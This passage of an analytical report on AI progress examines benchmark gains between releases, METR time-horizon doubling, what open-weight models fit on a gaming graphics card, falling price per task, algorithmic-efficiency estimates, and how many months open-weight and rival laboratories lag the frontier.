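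Progress was slower on Humanity's Last Exam, the set of expert questions. In November 2025, roughly the midpoint of the 20 months, Gemini 3 scored 37.4%, Storyboard18 reported, compared with 31.64% for the previous record-holder, GPT-5 Pro. The best score therefore rose by 24 points in each half of the period, which removed 28% of the shortfall in the first half and 38% in the second. Both figures are below the 50% within a year that a fair test of the repair claim would require.

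Google has since reported in *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* that the model scored 71.3% on HLE-Diamond. That is a different test, not a selection of questions from the exam, so the score cannot extend this series.

FrontierMath Tier 4 consists of research-level mathematics problems. The figure of about 5% dates from July 2025 and comes from the original 50 problems. In June 2026 Epoch released a corrected second version with 43 Tier 4 problems (Epoch AI, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). Some of the rise from 5% to 97.6% probably comes from the corrections, because a model gets no credit for a correct answer when the answer key is wrong. Comparing scores within version 2 avoids this problem. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, scored 83.0%, and eight weeks later GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, removing 86% of the shortfall. With 43 problems, however, each is worth more than two points, so the final gain depends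 on a handful of solutions.

### One release compared with the next

OpenAI compared the same two models on several other tests. The figures in this table come from OpenAI, as The Next Web and Vellum, a company that sells tools for building AI applications, reported them:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 83.0% | 97.6% | 86% |
| BenchCAD (rebuilding engineering designs from images) | 83.3% | 95.9% | 75% |
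| Scientific workflows | 22.4% | 64.6% | 54% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (work on a computer's command line) | 37.3% | 57.9% | 33% |
| AutomationBench (office work across software) | 18.1% | 41.4% | 28% |
| BrowseComp (finding facts on the web) | 90.4% | 91.5% | 11% |

A single release removed more than half of the shortfall within two months on three of the six tests, and a third or less on the other three. OpenAI chose which tests to publish, so this table's average probably overstates the improvement on a customer's own work.

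The independent estimate is smaller. Artificial Analysis gave Astra 53 points on its Intelligence Index, 6 more than Sol. If the index worked like an exam with a maximum of 100, Astra would have closed 11% of the gap between Sol's score and full marks. Astra at its highest setting also cost about 60% more per task than Sol, so some of the gain came from spending more on each answer.

GPT-6.2 Astra improved by a similar amount in November, from about 57 points to 62 on a newer version of the index. OpenAI again reported larger gains on its internal tests. For the version of GPT-6.2 used in ordinary ChatGPT conversations, it reported a rise from 47.4% to 71.7% in image understanding and from 62.5% to 78.1% in following complex instructions, according to Mynavi News' *ChatGPTに「GPT-6.2」が登場。画像理解やWeb検索、複雑な指示への追従性を強化* (2026). These gains closed 46% and 42% of the shortfall from a perfect score,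 compared with 27% on OpenAI's test of professional tasks at the lowest reasoning setting.

How much a point release improves on its predecessor can depend on the test, as Anthropic's November release shows. Mythos 5.2, the restricted version of Fable 5.2, found 14.4% more software vulnerabilities than Mythos 5.1 on one of Anthropic's internal tests. On the company's other tests of the same skill, it was roughly level with the older Opus 5.5, Mediasat reported.

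These results suggest that one release seldom fixes most of its predecessor's failures, but several in succession can. If each release removes 11% of the remaining failures, 79% of the original failures are left after two releases, 56% after five, and just under half after six. At OpenAI's recent pace, six releases take about a year, which fits the slow end of the six-to-twelve-month claim on a broad index. Failures halve much sooner on tests where scores are rising steeply.

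### The length of tasks

METR's time horizon has no maximum score, so analysts can't measure how far a model falls short of it and instead describe the horizon's growth by how long it takes to double. If it doubles every four months, it grows by a factor of 2^(m/4) in m months, which is about 2.8 in six months and 8 in twelve.

METR's figures support a doubling time of about that length. On METR's January 2026 task set, the 50% horizon rose from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months later, which is a doubling every 3.7 months. METR's fit to all the leading models since 2024 gave a doubling time of 89 days, or just under three months. In March METR corrected its method, which reduced the values for recent models by up to 20%. Taking the full 20% off Opus 4.5 and nothing off Claude 3.7 Sonnet lengthens the 3.7-month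 doubling time to 4.3 months.

The ECI gives almost the same answer. When Epoch AI launched the index, it found that a gain of 5 points roughly corresponded to one doubling of METR's horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon should double 2.8 times a year, or every 4.3 months. The agreement is reassuring but not independent confirmation, because Epoch observed the relationship at one moment and both measures rely on tasks that a computer can mark, which may be the tasks on which models have improved fastest.

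The choice of period matters more. Over METR's whole series since 2019, the horizon doubled about every seven months. At that rate it would grow by a factor of 1.8 in six months and 3.3 in a year. The one-year factor is less than half what the recent rate implies. Segreto uses the seven-month doubling time, and he prefers time horizons to benchmarks because time horizons have no visible ceiling.

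METR's tasks can reliably measure time horizons only up to 16 hours. METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, and at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview in the spring. Two more doublings at the four-month rate would have taken the best models past 60 hours by late November, but METR's existing tasks could not have shown whether they got there. Any claim of an eightfold increase over the past year therefore relies partly on extrapolation.

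When a model's time horizon grows eightfold, its success rate on tasks at the old length rises from 50% to a higher figure that depends on the slope of the fitted curve, but its failure rate does not necessarily fall to an eighth. A customer with a fixed list of two-hour jobs would see a large improvement but still have to check the work.

### Tests that were already within reach

A sceptic can object that models master benchmarks quickly because people build them where success is already near. A test is useless if every model passes it, and it shows no progress and attracts little attention if every model fails it for years, so the tests that people publish, run and write about lie just below the steep part of the S-curve. In the invented example above, scores that start at 2% are close to 100% after four periods. On a harder test, scores that start at 0.01% would still be at about 0.5%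 after two periods, and few people would report on them.

The way indexes choose tests adds to the effect. Epoch AI looks for benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, unsaturated and widely used. These criteria are sensible for comparing models, but a test that every model fails is rarely widely used. Developers then work hardest on the tests that customers look at.

ARC-AGI-3 is evidence against the strongest version of this objection. Its designers picked environments that people could solve and the best models almost completely failed. A score of 0.5% gave little sign that success was near, yet models using the standard harness closed more than half of the shortfall within six months. But the designers still needed tasks that a computer could score. All four tests in the benchmark histories use such tasks, while much paid work can't be scored this way.

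A lifetime of six to twelve months is short, even for a published test. Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* reports that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. The two figures are compatible because saturation requires closing more than half of the shortfall. But they do not support the stronger idea that models will be able to do by next year whatever they fail at today.

Some tests remain harder for models than others. In July 2026 Epoch AI launched EBR-bench, which uses a complex board game to test whether models improve at a task with repeated attempts. Models struggled with it, according to the July edition of *The Epoch Brief*, which also reported a best score of 56% on another test, MirrorCode. In November Google reported 56.3% for Gemini 4 Neon on AutomationBench, the highest result so far and 15 points above GPT-6 Astra's September score. The best result on SWE-sweep, a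 coding test, was 39.0% in Google's own programming environment. The same model scored 12.8% with a simpler public harness.

It is too early to call most of these benchmarks resistant. EBR-bench had existed for only a few months, and ARC-AGI-3 looked just as hard at the same age. Humanity's Last Exam is better evidence because it has a longer record. After about 20 months, models still failed more than a third of its questions.

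Progress is harder to track on work without a definite right answer, and a new generation can be worse at it. Every, a media and software company whose team of 30 tests new models on its own work, called GPT-6.2 Astra "a real step back for writing" in a review that Mowshowitz quotes. The team also found that the model stopped too early when asked to build a complete piece of software. Mowshowitz himself complained that it could solve extremely hard problems but had trouble working out what the user wanted, a weakness he thought earlier models had already overcome. He also quotes several users who liked it, mostly for mathematics and other difficult technical work.

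These opinions come from people who chose to comment, so they cannot show how common the problem is. But they are about the same model that scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with OpenAI's memory features. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, conceded at its release that the company had more work to do on making its models "nice to work with". Customers who disliked the last model's prose or judgment could learn little from the benchmark results about whether the new one had fixed the problem.

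## How soon the same capability becomes cheaper and smaller

Many people who use AI don't need the best model on sale. If last year's flagship sorted their invoices well enough, they mainly want to know when they can get the same work for a tenth of the price, or from a model that runs on their own computer. The price claim is about this delay, which Epoch AI was measuring when it arrived at "6 to 12 months".

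### What fits on one gaming card

Venkat Somala and Luke Emberson carried out that study for Epoch AI in August 2025. They compared the best models of any size with the best open-weight models that fit on a single gaming graphics card.

A card runs a model at full speed only if the whole model fits in the card's own memory. Somala and Emberson estimated the memory needed as

memory = weights + cache + overhead.

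The weights are the model's parameters. People who run models at home often compress them to about four bits each, which comes to 0.54 bytes per parameter in practice. The cache stores intermediate results for every *token*, or word fragment, that the model has read or written so far, so it grows with the length of the exchange. Epoch allowed 6.6 GiB for a cache of 8,000 tokens and 2 GiB for overhead. (A GiB is about 1.07 billion bytes.)

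Nvidia's RTX 4090 card has 22.4 GiB of memory. Subtracting the cache and the overhead leaves 13.8 GiB, enough for about 27 billion parameters. The newer RTX 5090 has 29.8 GiB, and the same calculation gives a maximum of about 40 billion parameters.

Somala and Emberson then applied the trend-line method to four measures of capability and averaged the lag over the whole period. S-shaped curves gave nearly the same results as straight lines. The table shows their averages next to the lag of a single release in the same data, the best small model of summer 2025:

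| Measure | Average lag from trend lines | Best small model | First frontier model at that level | Lag for this pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 7.4 months | EXAONE 4.0 32B, 74% | o1, 75% | 7.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge and reasoning) | 7.3 months | EXAONE 4.0 32B, 82% | o1, 84% | 7.3 months |
| Artificial Analysis index | 6.3 months | Qwen3 30B, 53 | o3-mini, 55 | 5.9 months |
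| LMArena | 12.4 months | Qwen3 30B, 1,382 | o1, 1,398 | 7.8 months |

The two methods agree closely except on LMArena, where small models were gaining 125 points a year and the frontier 80. At those rates the lag shrinks by almost seven months a year, so the average lag over the whole period is well above the latest lag. The first three rows are not independent, because the index included the other two tests.

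LMArena ratings also give some support to Epoch's warning about small models tuned to particular tests. Microsoft's Phi-4, which has 15 billion parameters, scored 57.5% on the science test GPQA Diamond in December 2024, compared with 31% for the June 2023 version of GPT-4. But LMArena voters rated the old GPT-4 slightly higher, at 1,275 to Phi-4's 1,258. Voters reward style as well as substance, so this does not prove that Microsoft tuned Phi-4 to the test. Still, someone who chose Phi-4 for its science score could have been disappointed with it in ordinary use.

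Epoch took its scores from leaderboards and developers and did not run the compressed models on a graphics card, so its lags probably don't account for any quality lost to compression. It also excluded models that need heavier compression or have to use some of the computer's ordinary memory. Including them would shorten the lag modestly, but their answers would be slower or worse.

The 8,000-token allowance is a bigger problem. Some reasoning models average 20,000 tokens per answer, according to Epoch. At that length the cache grows to about 15 GiB, which lowers the ceiling to roughly 25 billion parameters on the newer card and 11 billion on the older one. Both small models in the table are reasoning models, and neither would then fit on either card. Epoch points out that the cache can be shrunk, and its estimate assumes a design like that of Meta's Llama models, so the true ceilings vary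 by model. Still, the study's result is most reliable for short exchanges.

### Small models in 2026

Epoch AI does not seem to have repeated the study. As of late November 2026, its *Open-weight models* page, which lists its work on the subject, included no newer edition.

Artificial Analysis' *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (April 2026) is the nearest thing to an update. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 27B scored 42 on the version of the index then in use, level with GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort. Google's Gemma 4 31B scored 39, level with GPT-5 at low effort. Both can run on a MacBook when compressed.

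Qwen3.5 27B came out on 25 February 2026, according to Design for Online's *Qwen*, about six and a half months after GPT-5. The lag could be longer, because some other model may have reached 42 before GPT-5. The match is with GPT-5 at a middling reasoning setting, and GPT-5 can reason for longer.

The small models had also caught up unevenly. Qwen3.5 27B beat GPT-5 at medium effort by 55 to 46 on a set of agent tasks, in which a model works through many steps with software tools. But on AA-Omniscience, which tests factual knowledge and penalises made-up answers, it scored −42 and GPT-5 scored −10. A version of Qwen3.5 with 397 billion parameters scored −30. Artificial Analysis attributes the gap in factual knowledge to size, since a model needs parameters to store facts and can't make up for missing ones by reasoning more. This may matter little to a user who gives the model a search engine,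 but for one who relies on its memory, the lag will be much longer than six months.

The next small Qwen model, Qwen 3.8 27B, came even closer to the frontier. In August it matched GPT-5.6 Luna at Luna's highest setting, as Willison noted in *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* (2026). In the June data that yaroslavvb collected, the first closed model to score 51 or more was GPT-5.4, from March. That would put a model small enough to run on a gaming graphics card a little over five months behind the frontier, which is less than Epoch's range. The estimate is rough because Luna's score rose from 51 to 52 between July and August, and a one-point shift could change which earlier model counts as the match.

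Artificial Analysis then changed the tests. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B* gives the same model a score of 20 on version 5.0.2 of the index, well above the median of 11 for comparable models but far below the 65 that Claude Fable 5.2 scored on version 5.0.1. In August, before the change, the small model was within about eight points of the leaders. The new version has many long agent tasks and hard specialist questions, on which small models seem to be furthest behind. To express the new gap in months, we would need to know when a frontier model would first have scored 20 on these tests.

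Laptops with a lot of memory can hold larger models than a gaming card can. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) tracks the best open-weight model that fits on a MacBook Pro with 128 GB, a limit that stayed the same from May 2024 to May 2026. Over that period, the best score on the Artificial Analysis index rose from 10 to 47. The article calls this a doubling of intelligence every 10.7 months and compares it with Moore's law. But doubling is not a meaningful measure for an index score, because a different set of tests would give a different ratio. The improvement is still real, and none of it came from extra memory. Part of it depends on heavy compression, since the model that scored 47 fits only if much of it is stored at about two bits per parameter. If Artificial Analysis tested the uncompressed version, the laptop runs a worse model than the one that earned the score.

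*The LLM Time Machine*, a similar project by jhammant, ran the models on the laptop itself. The best model from September 2024, with 72 billion parameters, scored 71% on MMLU-Pro. Qwen 3.6 27B, from April 2026, scored 86% and wrote 22 tokens a second, compared with 8 for the older model. In Epoch's data, Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached 86% about thirteen months earlier, in March 2025. Frontier scores on this test bunch together near the top, so a difference of a point or two in Qwen's score would change the lag by months. The lag would be 16 months at 84% and 11 months at 87%.

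### Cheaper tiers from the same developer

Developers usually sell a flagship alongside one or two cheaper models. Anthropic released Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, in October 2025. It claimed that Haiku 4.5 was about as good at coding as Claude Sonnet 4, released five months earlier, at a third of the price and more than twice the speed. The comparison was Anthropic's own and covered only coding. Sonnet 4 was Anthropic's middle tier at the time, below its flagship, Opus 4.

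On the independent Artificial Analysis index of July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 59 at a cost of $1.04 per task (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Of the cheaper tiers, Terra scored 55 at about half that cost, and Luna scored 51 at about a fifth, or roughly 20 cents. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had been the first closed model at that level four months earlier. The gap is five months on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which matches Luna with GPT-5.3 Codex.

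Google's case is more extreme. Its mid-tier Gemini 4 Neon came out within about a month of the flagship, Carbon. Artificial Analysis found that Neon scored slightly higher and cost about 17% less per task. But that saving is small, and "mid-tier" is Google's own label. Carbon's ability was not yet available at a tenth of its price.

A tier's name is also a poor guide to value. Artificial Analysis' *How GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, Luna compare on intelligence vs cost* (2026) found that for every setting of Terra, some setting of Sol or Luna scored higher at the same or lower cost, or matched its score at a lower cost. All three were better value than GPT-5.5.

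Competition between flagship models can lower the price of a given level of capability faster than the release of a new cheap tier does. Claude Fable 5 scored 60 on the index after its release in June 2026. A month later, Sol scored within a point of it at about a third of the cost.

### Price per token and price per task

Developers charge by the token, so the simplest way to measure the price of a fixed capability is to track the price per token of the cheapest model that reaches a given score. Epoch AI found that this price fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. Its estimates of the decline ranged from a factor of 9 to a factor of 900 per year, depending on the level of performance.

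However, a buyer pays for finished work, and a reasoning model may use ten times as many tokens as an older one to finish the same job. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), at MIT's FutureTech group, accounted for this by measuring the cost of running a whole benchmark. They found that the price of a given score on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. At that rate, a capability costs a third as much after six to eight months and a tenth as much after 12 to 17 months. The drop Anthropic claims for Haiku 4.5, to a third of the price after five months, is slightly faster.

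Conffab's *State of the AI Model Landscape*, a summary of a conference talk, makes a looser claim that prices fall by a factor of 10 to 100 within six to eighteen months. Tenfold in eighteen months is about 5 times a year, while a hundredfold in six months is 10,000 times a year, so almost any measurement would fit. According to the talk, a customer's bill may rise anyway because reasoning models write more tokens and an agent can take 20 to 100 turns to finish one task.

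A model's price per token can rise much more than its cost per task. OODA Loop's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks* reports that OpenAI charged $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Astra, 2.5 times what it charged for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra used fewer tokens, so its cost per task was only about 60% higher.

For small models, by contrast, list prices tend to understate the cost of use. Qwen3.8 27B costs $0.50 per million input tokens and $3.00 per million output tokens, about a twentieth of Astra's launch price. Yet on version 5.0.2 of the Artificial Analysis index, it cost $3.53 and took nearly half an hour per task. Artificial Analysis calls that particularly expensive for an open-weight model of its size. Across the whole index, the model generated 128 million output tokens and processed 9.87 billion input tokens, because an agent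 reprocesses its earlier work at every step. The output tokens come to about $380 at list price. The input tokens would cost about $990 even if all of them qualified for the 80% discount on repeated text, so they account for most of the bill.

Models with equal scores can therefore cost very different amounts to use. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* reports that Claude Opus 4.8 and Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 both scored 57 on the index, but Opus cost $2.03 per task and Muse Spark cost $0.40. Alibaba's larger new model, Qwen3.8-Max, scored 11 points higher than its predecessor, but its cost per task rose from $0.54 to $1.13. A customer who upgrades automatically could see costs rise every year even while the price of any fixed level of capability keeps falling.

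### Why a fixed level becomes easier to reach

Better chips explain part of the fall in prices. Gundlach and colleagues removed the effect of hardware prices and looked only at open models to limit the effect of competition on margins. They estimate the remaining improvement at about threefold a year. It comes from better algorithms, meaning any way of getting more capability from the same computation.

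The same kind of progress determines how soon a developer with less computing power can copy a result. Suppose a frontier developer reaches some level using an amount C of training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations in training. If the compute needed for that level falls by a factor g every year, then t years later it is C/gᵗ. A follower with only C/k can reach the level once gᵗ = k, so

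t = ln k / ln g.

The months to wait for various values of g and k are:

| Yearly fall in compute needed (g) | A third of the compute (k = 3) | A tenth (k = 10) | A hundredth (k = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12 | 25 | 50 |
| 6 | 7 | 15 | 31 |
| 10 | 6 | 12 | 24 |
| 16 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 60 | 3 | 7 | 13 |

The wait grows with the logarithm of the compute gap, so a follower with a hundredth of the compute waits only twice as long as one with a tenth. If the follower's compute budget also grows by a factor of h every year, the denominator becomes ln g + ln h. At g = 3, a follower that starts with a tenth of the compute and doubles its budget every year waits 15 months instead of 25.

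The result depends heavily on g, which is hard to measure. The lowest value in the table, 3, comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024). The paper studied models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed fell about threefold a year. But it covered only *pre-training*, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Much of the progress since late 2024 has come from later stages, so 3 is probably too low for recent models.

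*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, estimates g in several ways. One method directly compares how much compute models of similar capability needed at different dates. The results range from 2 to 400, with a median of about 10, and the paper calls this method quite unreliable. The 6 in the table is between this median and the older estimate.

The two highest values come from applying the direct method to more models, using Epoch's estimates of training compute and the Artificial Analysis scores of models released from 2023 to 2025. For each of several scores, the analyst finds the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model and fits a line to their compute over time. The median rate is a 16-fold reduction in compute per year. An average that gives more weight to scores with better data is 57-fold.

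These numbers remain high after removing Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3, two models that used a great deal of compute for what they could do. Without them, the average falls from 57 to 44 and the median stays at 16. A critic had objected that such wasteful models produced the high numbers, because the next model to match them would look like a leap in efficiency even if nobody had discovered anything. The critic accepted that this result answered the original objection, but also pointed out that the rates for individual scores ran from just over 1 a year to more than 19,000, depending on the score and on which models the analyst included. That is too much scatter to establish a precise value. Later models are also more likely to be tuned to the tests, and reasoning models do more of their computing when they answer, which training compute does not include.

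For example, Alibaba released Qwen3-30B-A3B about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B. The newer model was better and took roughly a tenth of the compute to train. In the formula, k = 10 and t = 7.5 months give a g of about 40. This is one developer's experience. Alibaba may also have trained the newer model partly on the outputs of stronger models, but most followers can do the same.

The consumer-card study also suggests that g is well above 3. With g = 3, a lag of 7.4 months would mean that the small models had about half the frontier's training compute. But Qwen3-30B-A3B took less than 10²⁴ operations to train, while Epoch estimates that GPT-4, a model two years older, took about 2 × 10²⁵. A g between 10 and 60 fits the observed lags better, although the training compute of o1 and the other closed models in that comparison is not publicly known. For planning, it seems reasonable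 to expect a follower with a tenth of the compute to catch up in 7 to 12 months, though 15 would not be surprising.

Xiao and colleagues (2024) proposed a similar rule for parameters, the *densing law*, under which the number needed for a given performance halves about every three months. At that rate, the number falls by a factor of 16 in a year, and a model a tenth the size of today's should match its performance after about ten months.

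Some pairs of models in Epoch's data show an even faster decline. In January 2025, a DeepSeek model with 33 billion parameters scored 62% on GPQA Diamond and 74% on MMLU-Pro. By the end of May, a DeepSeek model with 8 billion parameters scored 61% and 74%, so the size needed for these scores had halved about every two months. In August, Tencent's Hunyuan 4B, with half as many parameters as the smaller DeepSeek model, also scored 61% on GPQA Diamond but only 52% on MMLU-Pro. Small models had kept their ability to reason about science questions better than their breadth of knowledge, much as Artificial Analysis found with Qwen3.5 in 2026.

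### Gains after a model's release

People keep finding ways to get more from a model after its release without changing its parameters, though this report has so far treated capability as fixed on release day. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, calls these improvements "non-model gains" and distinguishes them by what the user adds.

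The simplest addition is more computation for each answer. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model performed about as well as OpenAI's o3-mini at high effort by using recursive self-aggregation, a technique in which a model drafts many solutions and repeatedly combines them. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Google's generally stronger Gemini 3 on several well-known benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens.

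Users can also build better software around the model. Google's Big Sleep, a language model equipped with a code browser and a debugger, was the first AI agent to find a previously unknown vulnerability in real software. Once someone publishes the design of such a system, others can reuse it with whatever model they have.

For some tasks, specialised data matters most. Goemans and colleagues cite research in which specialised datasets improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in pre-training compute would have. At g = 10, that equals three years of ordinary algorithmic progress. They add that the effect is hard to estimate when the data is secret, such as a government's files on weapons or undisclosed software flaws.

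GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, but it might have scored around 30% with the newer software that OpenAI used for Astra. A commenter in the forum thread on kibae's *GPT-6 Astra* post quotes this estimate from a note in the published scorecard. If the estimate is right, a model already on sale could have reached 30%, so anyone who dated the arrival of that score by the release of a new model would have put it too late.

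These gains can shorten a follower's lag only if the leader benefits less from the same methods. A better debugger, for example, helps both. Extra tokens help the follower most when the leader's customers have no reason to pay for them, but they also raise the follower's users' costs. If a model costs a tenth as much per token as the leader but needs 2.5 times as many tokens to match it, its users save 75% per task, not 90%.

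## How far behind open-weight models and rival laboratories are

The flagship open-weight models from Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai are far too large for a gaming graphics card and need a rack of expensive servers to run. People usually mean these models when they say that open-weight AI is a certain number of months behind. Estimates of that gap published since 2024 range from about two months to 22 months.

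### Epoch's answers since 2024

Epoch AI first estimated in 2024 that open models lagged closed ones by 5 to 22 months, depending on the benchmark. It had no combined index at the time, so it compared the models one benchmark at a time. The range is now mainly of historical interest.

In October 2025 Epoch AI repeated the comparison on the ECI and found that open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.3 months. The average score gap was 7 points, with an interval from 0 to 14. The gap was close to zero for seven weeks in 2024. Epoch rated Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B, released that July, on a par with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, until OpenAI released o1-mini.

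Epoch AI also found that Chinese models lagged American ones by an average of seven months, with a range of 4 to 14. The longest lag ended in May 2024, when a Chinese model first overtook GPT-4. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, stayed ahead of Chinese models for nine months, until Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 overtook it by about one point in January 2026.

Epoch notes that the Chinese gap closely resembles the open-weight one, because nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight. Yet its average is twice as long. Part of the reason is that Llama 3.1 405B is American, so it shortens one average and not the other. The two studies also used different rules:

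| Period | Follower | Average lag | The follower has caught up when | Average taken over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2023 to October 2025 | Open-weight | 3.5 months | the difference is not statistically significant | capability levels |
| 2023 to December 2025 | Chinese | 7 months | it is within one point | days |
| January to May 2026 | Open-weight | 4 months | it wins in at least 5% of resamples | days |
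| January to May 2026 | Open-weight | 6 months | its central score is higher | days |

The two 2026 rows are the lenient and strict versions of one study. For the lenient version, Epoch AI compared the open and closed models' scores within each resample of the benchmark data, so an error that raised or lowered both scores together would mostly cancel out. This study and the earlier one are weak evidence that the lag grew. Epoch describes the four-month result as slightly larger than the earlier three months, but averaging over days tends to give a longer lag than averaging over levels, and four months is well inside the earlier interval.

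The average score gap in 2026 was 8 points, with an interval from 7 to 11. Dividing that by the slope would imply a lag of nearly seven months. The last day of the study, 28 May, shows why the reported lag is three months shorter. The best open-weight model that day was Kimi K2.6, with 151.6 points, and GPT-5.5 Pro led with 159.4. Dividing that gap by the slope gives 6.6 months. On central scores, the frontier passed Kimi's level on 18 November 2025 with Gemini 3 Pro, which makes the lag 6.3 months. But if Kimi counts as tied with GPT-5.2 Pro, which scored 2.6 points more, the frontier didn't pull ahead until GPT-5.3 Codex on 5 February, and the lag falls to 3.7 months.

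The score gap also varied a lot within those five months. It was about 6 points when Kimi K2.5 came out in January and 9.5 after GPT-5.4 Pro came out in March. Kimi K2.6 cut it back to 6 on 20 April, and three days later GPT-5.5 Pro widened it to almost 8. Depending on the day they measured it, someone could have concluded that open models were catching up or falling behind.

### Lags on release day

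Sebastian Raschka, who writes books and a newsletter on language models, instead measured the lag for individual releases. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), he used Artificial Analysis's Progress Index and counted each lag back from the day the model's weights became public.

| Open-weight model | Days behind at release |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | 95 |
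| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | 175 |

These five numbers show no clear trend. The shortest lag is for a Chinese model from November 2026, and the longest is for an American model released four weeks later. The second-shortest is more than two years old.

Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Fable 5.1 when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December, when Raschka published his figures, no better open-weight model had appeared, so the lag had grown from 64 days to 93. Doubleword's linear trend had put the lag at zero on that date. Anthropic's release of Fable 5.2 in the meantime widened the score gap on the Progress Index to 31 points (368 to 337) but did not affect the lag, which is counted from the date Fable 5.1 reached Kimi's level.

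Ergo, the best American open-weight model, matched June's Claude Fable 5. In early December, an organisation that refused to run Chinese models was therefore about six months behind, while one that accepted them was about three months behind.

Raschka adds that laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with private models. SemiAnalysis gives an idea of how much earlier. If Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February, it took another 114 days to release Fable 5. Counting from the end of Mythos's training, Ergo would be 289 days behind rather than 175, although Amazon presumably also took some time to release Ergo after training it.

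Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, has also published estimates. In July 2026 it announced that the performance gap had narrowed to "just 3%", which is a difference in scores, not time. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that Mozilla's September update estimated a lag of about 4.4 months by fitting trends to METR's time horizons. That agrees with Epoch's lenient figure, though the two estimates use different kinds of measurement. However, METR had tested few recent Chinese models as of the spring, so the fit may depend on a handful of points. Mozilla also campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer has described the report as partly advocacy.

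### The claim that catch-up time halves

SemiAnalysis claims that catch-up time halves from one era to the next, and the three measurements it relies on roughly fit that pattern. The early era starts with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which scored 75.7 on SemiAnalysis's composite. Meta's Llama 2 70B, the first open-weight model to come anywhere near it, scored 39.9. Open models closed that gap with Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, about 17 months after OpenAI began selling GPT-3.5 Turbo to developers. In the reasoning era, DeepSeek's R1 started only 12.1 points behind o1, and its May 2025 update matched o1 after 8.5 months. In the current era, which SemiAnalysis calls agentic, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months.

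But the halving depends on which models are chosen. SemiAnalysis also reports that DeepSeek V3 matched GPT-4o in December 2024, seven and a half months after GPT-4o's release. Measuring the first era from that release would give gaps of 7.5, 8.5 and 4.8 months, which isn't a halving. The 17-month figure is also doubtful, because open-weight models had clearly passed GPT-3.5 Turbo on Epoch's index by May 2024. Starting the last era with GPT-5.2 raises the final figure from 4.8 months to six.

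Closed laboratories also sped up. SemiAnalysis counts a new frontier model every 213 days in the early era, every 120 in the reasoning era and every 51 in the agentic era. Open models therefore took about 2.4 frontier release cycles to catch the first model of the early era, 2.2 in the reasoning era and 2.9 in the agentic era (or 3.6 with GPT-5.2). By this measure, open models have not gained on closed ones. The measure somewhat understates their progress, since each release now adds less than it used to, but it suggests that much of the halving in catch-up time reflects a faster cycle for everyone.

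Kimi K3 scored higher than Claude Fable 5 on SemiAnalysis's composite, but the firm does not treat the composite as conclusive, and its staff still prefer Fable for their daily work.

### Closed rivals

Rivals that keep their weights private are usually much closer to the leader. Raschka's method can be applied to the scores in Epoch AI's data of May 2026, using central estimates:

| Model | Released | First model at that level | Days behind |
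|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | GPT-5 | 109 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex, the same day | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February 2026 | itself | 0 |
| Meta's Muse Spark | 8 April 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex | 62 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 April 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56 |
| Kimi K2.5 (open-weight) | 27 January 2026 | GPT-5 | 173 |
| GLM-5 (open-weight) | 11 February 2026 | o3 | 301 |
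| GLM-5.1 (open-weight) | 7 April 2026 | GPT-5 | 243 |
| Kimi K2.6 (open-weight) | 20 April 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro | 153 |

The closed models were 0 to 109 days behind, and the open-weight models were 153 to 301 days behind. The figure in any single row is uncertain, but the two groups do not overlap. An estimate of six to twelve months would have been too long for Anthropic, Google or Meta in this period and about right for Z.ai.

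Not every closed rival keeps up. xAI's Grok 4.5, from July, was about seven months behind on Epoch's September scores. A laboratory's position can also change quickly. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model from April 2025, was almost seven months behind at release, while its Muse Spark, released a year later, was two months behind. Meta did not publish Muse Spark's weights, so its recovery shortened the lag of rival laboratories but not of open-weight models.

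### Published methods and distillation

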